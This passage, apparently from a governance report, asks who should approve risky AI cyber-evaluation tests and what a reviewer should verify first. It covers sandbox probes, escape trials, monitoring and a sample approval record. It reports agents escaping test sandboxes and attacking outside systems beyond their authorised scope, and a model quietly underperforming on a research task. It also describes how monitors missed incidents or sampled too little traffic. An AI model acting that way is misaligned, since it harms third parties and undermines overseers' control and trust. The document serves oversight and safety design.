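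The research lead understands the test best but is also the person who most wants to run it. A committee can pool knowledge from five departments, but its members share the blame. An executive can answer for the decision but probably can't tell from a network diagram whether the agent could get out of the test environment. No one inside the company has permission from the people outside it who might be hurt.

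Under NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), "a single responsible, authoritative individual", rather than a committee, makes each decision to accept a risk. NASA's policy for safety and mission success (2022) also requires independent technical authorities to agree or disagree with decisions that significantly affect safety. They consider whether the technical case is adequate and whether the decision maker is senior enough to accept this much risk.

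The second question is easy to overlook, but asking it would stop a team at an AI company from sending a Level 3 test to a friendly manager who can only approve Level 1 tests.

### A reviewer with a veto and an executive who answers

For the capture-the-flag test, the arrangement could work like this:

1. The engineer submits the exact setup, including every shared service and what each service can reach.
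2. A technical reviewer from outside the project examines it. She either agrees that the evidence supports the claimed limits or refuses, naming the defect and what would fix it.
3. If she agrees, the executive decides whether the result is worth the remaining risk. She may still say no.
4. If the reviewer refuses, the executive cannot approve the test. The team can change the setup or ask a second technical reviewer to look at it.

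The executive is the accountable owner. The reviewer answers for the quality of her own examination.

An executive who could overrule the reviewer would reduce the veto to advice, probably in the weeks before a launch, when the veto matters most. NASA's early version sent disagreements to headquarters, but for AI tests a second technical opinion seems better than a more senior one, because people higher up the company usually feel more pressure to meet the launch date and know less about the network.

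There are precedents for giving a safety function this much power. In 2002 a space shuttle task force proposed that an independent safety office hold one of three "keys" to a launch, so that it could stop any flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered this solution imperfect but agreed that an independent function should be able to halt preparations.

Two people can also make each other careless. The executive may sign because the reviewer saw no problem, while the reviewer may not raise a doubt because the executive makes the final decision. The best protection is for them to sign different statements, as in NASA's three certifications. The reviewer states which routes she examined and what she found. The executive states why the company needs the result and why a safer test would not provide it. Neither can then use the other's signature as an excuse, because each signature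 covers a different question.

### Limits on risk to outsiders

This pair still has no authority from the people outside. NASA says it will obtain consent from an official who represents those exposed to potential harm, unless following an applicable standard or policy already establishes that consent. A 2008 NASA policy, since replaced, required formal consent from the person taking a risk to human safety and from that person's supervisors.

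A consent rule applied strictly to everyone on the internet would forbid almost all tests, since any sandbox might fail. A company could instead give the executive different powers over different risks. She could accept risks to the company itself, and she could let an agent reach a named external system if the system's owner had agreed in writing. For risks to anyone else, she would have to stay within limits set by the board.

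If the board stated its limit as a probability, it would be hard to verify that a test met it. Suppose the board allows at most a one in 10,000 chance that a test will touch a stranger's computer. For a test of 2,000 independent runs, the limit is about one in 20 million per run. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, a team would need about 60 million runs without an incident, and it would have to repeat them whenever the model changed.

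No company could check such a limit by experiment, but a limit on the setup itself is far easier to enforce. The board could rule that no agent without filters may attack anything while it has a route to a system whose owner has not agreed. The submarine safety programme that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board admired is similar in that its quantitative assessments are deterministic rather than based on estimated probabilities. Such a rule cannot account for unknown flaws, but the reviewer can at least tell whether a setup complies.

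### The three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk among three lines. The first line is the teams that do the work and manage its risks day to day. The second advises and challenges them, and usually includes risk management and compliance. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

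Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, applied this model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). He argues that it could expose gaps where no team covers a risk, make risk management more effective, and help the board oversee executives. The hypothetical capture-the-flag test had such a gap because four teams each did their work but nobody examined the combination.

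The model does not by itself determine who should approve a test. The executive who wants the result fits most naturally in the first line, and the technical reviewer in the second. But a reviewer with a veto shares in the decision rather than only advising on it, so someone else needs to check how she uses the veto.

Internal audit is well suited to checking the reviewers' work, provided that the auditors never approve tests themselves, since they would be poor judges of their own approvals. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* states the principle as "an individual cannot grade his or her own work". The auditors could sample past approvals and refusals and tell the board whether the reviewers had examined what they claimed to.

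In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argues that auditors could give the board a more accurate picture of risk and receive reports from whistleblowers. He also admits that audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can spot bad practice. Hiring auditors with that skill may be the hardest of these problems for an AI company to solve, since people who can find a hidden route out of a sandbox have many other job offers.

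In 2025, Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a paper on models that a company uses only internally. They argue that an unreleased model can do serious damage while few people outside the company know it exists. Among other measures, they propose rules on who may use such a model and for what, a technical team to oversee its use, and a separate oversight board above that team.

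Their main subject is everyday internal use, such as letting a model write the company's code, but their two-layer design resembles a reviewer paired with someone more senior, except that the top layer is a group. A group is well placed to set policy for internal use, which changes slowly, but a single person needs to decide whether a particular test may run on a given day.

### Whether committees blur responsibility

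When a committee approves a test, no single member is clearly responsible. If seven people approve a test that goes wrong, each can truthfully say that the other six agreed. This is a good reason to follow NASA and make one named person responsible for the final decision.

That argument is weaker against letting a committee review the setup. The fault in the capture-the-flag example came from a gap between the teams, and putting the infrastructure engineer in the same room as the evaluator might have exposed it. But people may stay quiet in a committee. In the meetings during Columbia's last flight, participants felt pressure to speak briefly and only about their own speciality, so a chair who took silence for agreement would have learned little.

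The company can ask each member to write down, before the meeting, her view of her own part and any doubts about someone else's. The Navy's reactor programme goes further. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, its leaders hold management responsible for a thorough and critical examination when nobody offers a minority opinion.

Naming one accountable person also has a risk. The same investigators warned against replacing or retraining the individual closest to a failure and believing the problem solved. The executive in this scheme should therefore answer for more than a single bad approval. If she approved 40 tests in a month with two reviewers to examine them, she should also answer for their workload.

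### Whether vetoes slow down safety research

A veto will delay some good tests, and each additional person who holds one will delay more. Suppose every reviewer misses 20% of dangerous setups and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. A company submits 200 setups, of which 10 are dangerous.

| People with a veto | Dangerous setups that get through | Safe setups held up |
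|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| One | 2 | 19 |
| Two | 0.4 | 36 |
| Three | 0.1 | 51 |

The error rates are invented, but the pattern holds for a wide range of them. The first veto stops eight dangerous tests. The third stops only about 0.3 more, on average, and holds up another 15 safe ones. Real reviewers would do worse, because they often make the same mistakes as each other. If all three rely on a document that wrongly describes the sandbox as closed, the second and third only add delay. These figures support using one reviewer with time and access rather than a long series of approvals.

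Most tests fall below Level 3 and do not need to wait for the reviewer. For the rest, the company can set a deadline of a few days. If the reviewer misses it, the request should go to another reviewer, and the test should not start by default. If tests did start by default, a team could get a difficult setup approved by submitting it when everyone was busy.

A more serious version of the objection is that tests reveal dangers, so a late test could leave the public exposed for longer. Whether it does depends on what the company does with the model in the meantime. If the company holds back the release until the test is finished, the delay mostly costs it money. If it releases the model on schedule without the result, the public is exposed for longer, but the release decision is at least as much at fault as the veto.

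Stix and colleagues are right that an unreleased model can still do harm inside the company, where staff may be using it with its abilities unknown while the test waits. Some tests also study models already on the market, and delaying them gives attackers more time. In both cases, the reviewer should first look for a smaller test that can start at once, such as an offline version. The results might answer only half the question, but the company could use them to decide whether to restrict the model while the team fixes the full setup.

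## What AI companies' published rules assign

Most leading AI developers publish a document explaining how they will handle severe risks from their models. If the engineer with the capture-the-flag test checked her employer's document to see whose approval she needs, she would learn who decides whether to release a model and, at OpenAI, who can block its training. She would find it much harder to learn who can let her start a test.

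### What the frameworks were written to decide

Companies began publishing these documents, usually called safety frameworks or policies, in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had published one by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

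In these frameworks, a test mostly provides evidence for a later decision. The company measures what a model can do, compares the result with a threshold, and works out which safeguards the model needs. The frameworks contain much less about whether the test itself could hurt someone.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If an agent escaped from a test and did $1 million of damage to a small business, the damage would be a thousandth of the lower dollar threshold.

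OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller harms. It counts a model that evades its developer's controls as a loss-of-control risk, which fairly describes what happened in July. But an engineer cannot tell from these thresholds whether her sandbox needs anyone's approval.

### OpenAI's advisers, leaders and board committee

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The committee's early work included reviewing the criteria and test results for the launch of the o1 model, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*.

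The framework also requires safeguards during development, whatever the release plans, for any model that reaches the level OpenAI calls Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the first model at this level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

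However, OpenAI learns that a model is Critical largely by testing it, so the tests that reveal the danger may run before the stricter rules apply. OpenAI can reduce this problem by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out, as it says it has done before. Someone still has to decide how to run the first test, before anyone knows the model's level.

The Frontier Governance Framework does not name anyone who approves a test setup either. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models used internally that might get around oversight. It makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying with California's law and another with the European code. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

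Published roles may also differ from how a company makes decisions. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story, reports that two employees warned top executives months before the Hugging Face intrusion that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Employees said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions.

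The two employees spoke anonymously, and an OpenAI spokesman said the company takes security concerns seriously but needs to move faster. If the employees' account is right, the release date put pressure on the people deciding whether to slow the tests, the conflict of interest NASA's investigators had warned about. A published rule naming an approver would not have removed that pressure, but it would have given the employees a specific person to persuade.

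Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August. In September, OpenAI was still using the framework to classify Astra.

### Anthropic's policy and its Risk Reports

Anthropic's main framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the 2025 version, the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. Those decisions were about training and releasing models, not setting up a particular test.

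Anthropic updated the policy to version 3 in February 2026. According to its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026), the company now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, explaining its decisions about whether to continue developing and deploying its models, given the risks. The reports go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors. Independent outside parties can also review the reports.

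This arrangement lets more people outside management object. But a report published every few months can't be used to approve individual tests. A company that started 20 high-risk tests a month would start 60 to 120 between reports. A Risk Report could still set limits for all tests, as a board could.

Anthropic also controls who can use its models during evaluations, partly by requiring two people to authorise access. These controls protect the model from theft or misuse by an insider, but they do not determine what the model can reach once an authorised person starts a test.

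Anthropic has acknowledged a similar gap in its own security work. In April 2026 its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, and Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The effort covered model weights, computing clusters and the agents that employees use. Anthropic wrote in August that "what this work missed was evaluations," especially tests run by outside evaluators. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

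### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve a response plan, according to the policy wording quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). The policy lists the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as examples, but it joins the names with "and/or", so a reader can't tell which council must approve a given plan. The approval also comes after the test has run and produced a worrying result.

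Meta's 2025 framework based the company's response on how dangerous a model appeared. Meta would stop development at the highest risk level and hold back the release at the next. xAI's 2025 framework provided for "risk owners", people assigned to particular dangers such as cyberattacks. A risk owner comes closer to the accountable owner that a test needs, but the jobs differ, because someone could be responsible for cyber risk across the whole company and write sensible rules about it without ever seeing the network routes of a particular test.

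Google and Meta need to decide who should review and approve these tests as much as the other two companies do. According to DT Next, both have disclosed that their most advanced models escaped test environments and attacked other systems.

### What the repairs of 2026 assign

Anthropic's August practices come closest to a rule about starting a test. Under them, a sandbox's configuration "should be verified before every evaluation begins". That is the right time for the check, and it applies even to evaluations that will never lead to a release.

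Anthropic does not say who should verify it, though it names who is responsible for some other items in the same list. "Evaluation partners" should try out the sandbox before a run, and "evaluators" should monitor the agent during the run. Anthropic works with the evaluator on requests for internet access.

Whoever runs the sandbox will not necessarily verify it. In the incidents that led to these practices, neither Anthropic nor its partner had noticed the open connection. When two organisations share a test, each can reasonably assume the other has checked.

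The August practices also do not specify who approves the test once someone has verified the sandbox. Anthropic's training environments already have owners and must be recertified after repairs. Extending both rules to test setups would be a modest change.

OpenAI's changes deal more with what happens after a run has started. The company now monitors all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. If staff cannot dismiss an alert within 30 minutes, the flagged process stops, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In its August report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI also promised to clarify who has the authority to make decisions about incidents.

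The nearest equivalent for starting work is in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. Testing is part of the research stage, so the engineer could run her capture-the-flag test before the model's first review. OpenAI also says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which allows a review by the group but does not require one.

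OpenAI partly makes up for this with fixed rules. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and disconnects the whole computing cluster from the internet. When this barrier works, it protects people outside the company better than requiring an executive's approval would, because a hurried executive cannot waive it for a single test.

Someone still has to approve tests of the barrier. OpenAI regularly has its strongest models try to escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. These are among the riskiest tests a developer can run, because success means an agent has got out. OpenAI's September guidelines say such exercises should be "subject to a safety analysis", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. That requirement is close to what the engineer needs, but it doesn't specify who must accept the analysis.

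### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

OpenAI published the guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The developer has to make an argument that a reviewer can challenge, rather than only show that it completed a list of checks.

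*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Its definition of development lists designing, training, fine-tuning and applying safeguards, but not testing.

OpenAI now believes structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because new abilities can emerge as models improve, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

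A safety case would cover the model's alignment training, its containment and its monitoring. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press account of the guidelines, describes what happens once a team has written one:

1. Another employee writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
2. The training team responds to the dissent.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the research lead or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
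4. Internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

The run goes ahead only if none of the leaders refuses. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and the company should consider this in performance reviews. The accountable person therefore wants the run to happen, as in the federal system, while other people can stop it.

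The vetoes may be less independent than they look. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, reports that OpenAI's safety teams now answer to a vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer. If so, the head of safety may work for someone with a stake in the run. All three leaders may also rely on the same document. The dissent may therefore be the most useful part of the procedure, because its author has to look for what the document left out.

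The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that veto power is not limited to one level of management. The staff veto seems more useful, because an infrastructure engineer may know about a leaky service that the chief scientist has never heard of.

A more basic disagreement is over what a safety case has to prove. thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who complains that OpenAI assumes its training must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan would expect a company to train only if it can guarantee that it will not interfere with other people's systems. thezvi would accept some expected damage, provided that OpenAI could easily afford it and paid for it.

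Heelan's standard is closer to the limit on outside risk that a board could set, but nobody can guarantee that a sandbox has no unknown flaws. In a safety case, the company could at least state what it assumes about its sandbox, and who would be harmed and how badly if it were wrong. The leaders could then refuse a run whose worst outcome would harm people outside the company.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. However, The Indian Express notes that the September guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. Testing a finished model involves no training, so the guidelines do not clearly require a safety case for it.

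The same procedure could work for Level 3 tests. A developer starts far more tests than frontier training runs, so each case would have to be short. It might contain the exact setup, an argument that the agent cannot reach an external system, and a page of dissent from someone outside the project. Even a short case would be a waste of time for spreadsheet exercises with a released model.

### Release, training and testing compared

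The table sets out these rules for the three companies whose documents say most about who decides.

| Rule | What it governs | Who decides | Does it assign approval of a test before the first run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Safeguards for release, and for development if a model is Critical | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | Only indirectly, through the safeguards that a Critical model needs |
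| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Released models and some internal use | Two legal entities are responsible for compliance | Not stated |
| OpenAI, safety case guidelines | Frontier reinforcement learning runs | Senior leaders, each with a veto | No, they cover training runs |
| OpenAI, stage reviews | Moves from research to internal use and then to release | A safety review, which may involve the Safety Advisory Group | No, testing begins in the research stage |
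| Anthropic, Risk Reports | Continued development and deployment | Anthropic, with reports to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | No, they appear every three to six months |
| Anthropic, August practices | Cyber evaluations | Not stated | Requires verification, but verifier and approver not stated |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 policy | Response plans after an alert | One or more councils | No, the approval follows a test result |

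These companies may well have internal procedures that name an approver for every test, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do, including evaluators who need to know whom to call.

### Judging themselves by unpublished criteria

Even if a company named every decision-maker, outsiders might not be able to tell whether those people made good decisions. Critics object that AI companies write their own standards, keep important parts private, and then announce that they have met them.

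OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it uses "measurable thresholds" for cyber risk, but it describes the tiers in words. A Tier 2 model, for example, gives small organisations "substantial capability uplift". OpenAI decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model has reached a tier, but does not list them in the framework. It then makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. Judgement is unavoidable because a single score can mislead, but an outsider who disagreed with the result would not know which score or assumption to dispute.

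On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI published figures for its own models, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that such figures are hard to compare between companies. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

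The companies have reasons for secrecy. Model designs are commercially valuable, and a company cannot undo a leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, reports that when Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, it told employees not to share some categories of information, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. Companies could also argue for keeping the details of their sandboxes private, since an attacker could use those details.

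Secrecy can also make it harder for staff to seek outside help. OpenAI fired three safety researchers after an investigation into leaks. The company says they broke clear rules on sensitive information and were not fired for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and worry that OpenAI will use the affair as an excuse to close a channel to independent oversight.

One compromise lets a few outsiders see the private material and publish their conclusions. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, whose work is meant to complement the company's safety cases. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from a report, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

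That last right is important because readers can allow for evidence they know is missing. METR has said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share from an earlier pilot, according to Hindustan Times. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

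OpenAI already lists the officers who may propose changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, including the general counsel and the chief information security officer. OpenAI and the other companies could also publish the job title of whoever approves a test. This would reveal nothing about a model, so the reasons for keeping architectures and sandbox designs private, whatever their merits, don't apply.

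## What must be checked before the signature

Once a company has named a reviewer and an executive for the capture-the-flag test, the engineer has to give them evidence beyond her own assurance that the sandbox is closed. The most detailed public list of what that evidence should include is the set of practices Anthropic published on 31 August 2026, after concluding that it was relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

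Each practice catches faults that another would miss. A sandbox can be sealed but contain an impossible task, or have an open route out even though the task is well designed. The approver therefore needs evidence on every item and needs to know who gathered it.

### Proof that the sandbox is sealed

By default, the sandbox's only outside connection should be to the model. The infrastructure team or the outside evaluator, whichever runs the machines, has to build this. The technical reviewer, or a security engineer on her behalf, should then check it, because a builder who misunderstood the network will probably misunderstand it again while checking.

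She should test the network itself, since a configuration file only records what someone intended. From inside a container identical to the agent's, she tries to reach a range of outside addresses and internal services. Every attempt should fail except the connection to the model. She also has to run the same probe from a machine that has internet access to confirm that it works, because a broken probe would fail everywhere and make an open sandbox look sealed.

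The check catches routes that someone left open by mistake, and such mistakes seem to be common. When Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal tests, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. But a probe will not find an unknown flaw in a service that is supposed to be there.

### A supervised attempt to escape

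To find such flaws, Anthropic asks its evaluation partners to have the model look for ways out of the sandbox before the test. The model first studies the configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, and is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. Partners should do this at length because the test that follows may involve thousands of runs.

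The evaluator or the infrastructure team can run this trial, but the supervisor should be a security engineer who would recognise a partial escape. If the agent gets out, the engineer has a specific flaw to fix. Failure to escape is harder to interpret, because even 100 failed independent attempts would not prove that the sandbox will hold. The agent's true success rate could still be 3%, since at that rate 100 failures in a row would happen about one time in 20. If the agent tried equally hard in all 2,000 runs of the test, a 3% rate would mean about 60 escapes. The real number should be much lower, because most runs will not involve a determined attempt.

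The trial also assumes that the model is trying to escape. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the report Anthropic published that August, describes an experiment in which staff asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave. Claude improved existing methods but avoided inventing new ones, which staff discovered only three days later, when they went through the notebook by hand. Claude may have had good reasons to hold back, but an agent that quietly did so in an escape trial would make a weak sandbox look strong. Someone therefore has to read the failed attempts and judge whether they were serious.

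### A task the agent can finish

Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that the agent can solve the task in principle.

The person who wrote the challenge knows the intended solution, so she may misjudge whether someone else could find it. A colleague should solve the challenge from the agent's starting point, with the agent's tools. The testing team can then store that solution and replay it automatically before each batch of runs, in case the target has gone down. The colleague may also fail to solve the hardest challenges, such as those in OpenAI's set that no model had solved. For these, the writer can at least demonstrate that a permitted solution exists.

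An impossible task can make harm much more likely. After its incidents, Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 engaged in such behaviour in roughly 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these results apply to the real world. Even if the real rate were a tenth of the lower figure, 2,000 runs of an impossible task would produce about 60 harmful actions.

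### Why scope should be an instruction

In all four incidents that Anthropic later assessed, the prompt wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope or limited where the model could search for the flag. Under the August practices, testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

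The claim describes the network, so a fault in the network makes it false. An agent that reads the claim and then reaches a website can conclude either that the tester made a mistake or that the website is part of the simulation. If it concludes that the site is simulated, attacking it seems to be part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks its false claim may have led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real. Unlike the claim, an instruction still applies when the network is misconfigured, and the agent can follow it without knowing why it can reach the website.

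A claim about the network also leaves the agent to work out what it may attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was in scope because it was reachable from the exercise network and had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic re-ran parts of that transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

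Better wording may not be enough for every model. Anthropic also edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the environment was not a simulation. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. Neither experiment tested the effect of replacing a claim with an instruction, so the evidence for the new wording is indirect. But the change takes almost no effort, and OpenAI's preliminary finding that fuller instructions sharply reduced attacks on out-of-scope systems supports it.

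The research team usually writes the prompt. The reviewer should read it against the network probe results and strike out any statement about the environment that she can't confirm. The prompt should list the targets, permitted actions and network limits. It would also help to tell the agent to stop and report any route out that it discovers.

### A monitor and an exit that both work

Evaluators should use an automated monitor to watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the test. The monitor can be a model or a set of fixed rules, and Anthropic asks evaluators to give it the scope of the exercise. If a run goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

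When Anthropic tested its monitors on the behaviour from its own incidents, the new live monitors caught it reliably. Another new set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A fixed rule that ends the run whenever the container contacts an unlisted address would be less prone to this error, because it ignores the agent's explanation.

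The approver also has to check how much of the test the monitor will cover. A security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors sampled one category of internal traffic at a rate of 0.2%, and it places all the cyber incidents in that category. At that rate, the chance of sampling even one request from a harmful sequence of ten is only about 2%. That may be tolerable for spotting broad trends in harmless work, but a Level 3 test needs complete coverage.

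The security team can demonstrate the monitor with a drill, which a description in the test plan cannot replace. With no real route out, the agent's container requests a forbidden address, and the team shows that the run ends and that the person on duty receives the alert.

The agent should also have a way to end the run. In the fourth of the incidents Anthropic disclosed, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. A command for reporting a fault and stopping might have given it an alternative.

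### A filled-in record for 2,000 runs

The engineer can gather this evidence in a configuration record, as in the fictional example below. The engineer has copied the software packages into the sandbox and cut off the package service, which would normally lower the test to Level 2. But the new model is much stronger than any the sandbox has held before, so the test stays at Level 3.

| Item | Entry |
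|---|---|
| Test | Capture the flag, 40 challenges with 50 runs each |
| Prepared by | Anna Lund, test engineer |
| Technical reviewer | Peter Marsh, security engineer from outside the project |
| Approver and accountable owner | Joan Keller, vice president |
| Model and safeguards | Unreleased model, version 14; filters off, safety training on |
| Tools and credentials | Command line; packages copied in; no credentials for external systems; model key stored outside the sandbox |
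| Network, as measured | On 2 March, Marsh tried 60 outside addresses and every internal service from inside the container. Only the model connection worked. The same probe succeeded from an open machine. |
| Escape trial | 100 attempts, no escapes. Marsh read every transcript and had 8 attempts repeated because the agent had barely tried. |
| Solvability | A colleague solved 40 of 42 challenges. Lund removed the other two. |
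| Scope | Prompt lists targets, permitted actions and network limits as instructions. Lund renamed one fictional company that shared its name with a real one. |
| Monitoring and exit | Three planted violations. The monitor ended all three runs and alerted the duty engineer. The agent's own stop command worked. |
| Reviewer's doubts | Marsh did not examine the software that separates the virtual machines from their host. |
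| Reason for the test | Keller needs the result to choose safeguards for release. Published exercises no longer distinguish this model from its predecessor. |
| Limits | 2,000 runs of at most 8 hours each. The first 100 run alone, and Marsh reads any the monitor flagged before the rest begin. |
| Expiry | 17 March, or after run 2,000 if that comes first |
| Changes that cancel approval | Any new model version, tool, credential, route or shared service; any loosening of safeguards, instructions or monitoring; any change of host machine |
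| Changes that do not | Fewer runs, shorter runs, corrections to the scoring program |

The reviewer should list his doubts separately, because the executive could otherwise assume his approval covers everything. In this case, Keller can ask for more work on the host machine, or accept the gap because the host has no route to the outside either. If the host did have one, the board's limit might forbid the test, whatever she thought of the result.

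A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, calls on outside evaluators to provide a similar dated record of every run. The record would include the version of the test environment, the targets, the safeguards, the network policy actually in effect, an identifier for the stored evidence, and whether other customers shared the environment. The commentary borrows the idea from software companies, which want to know, months after a bad update, which version ran, who approved it and what changed.

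The network entry in the record has to come from a measurement. If someone copies "no internet access" from the specification and the specification is wrong, the record will repeat the mistake that investigators later need to find.

Anthropic's search shows how hard it is to trace faulty runs without such records. Its first scan covered roughly 141,000 runs but missed other transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed these in August while collecting material for METR, and they included the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them, which revealed no other case as severe. If the measured network policy had been recorded for each run, staff could have looked up the affected ones.

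### How an approval goes stale

Marsh measured the network on 2 March, and the last run might start two weeks later. Suppose other teams make 40 changes a month to the systems underneath the sandbox, and one in 100 of these opens a route or weakens a barrier. That is an average of 0.4 harmful changes a month. If they occur independently, the chance that none has happened after t months is e^(−0.4t), which is about 83% after two weeks and 30% after three months.

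An approval that lasted three months would probably be wrong before it expired. Even with a two-week limit, about one approval in six would be wrong by the last day, so the company also needs to cancel approvals when the setup changes. It cannot do this for every change, because with 40 changes a month the average approval would last less than a day, and teams would soon demand exemptions. The record therefore lists which changes cancel an approval.

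Software can enforce that list by comparing the setup with the record before each batch. In the earlier example of four teams that left a gap, this check would have blocked the June test until someone looked at the change to the package service, even if nobody on the infrastructure team knew about the test.

A comparison of this kind fails if the setup stays the same and people start using it for something else.

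### A setting that switched off two safeguards

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a failure that may have happened this way. AI companies pay people to converse with their models and rate the answers, and they use the ratings in training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic through the platforms used for this work. A setting meant only for internal use had switched them off and also stopped the system from recording or passing on traffic they would have flagged. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges.

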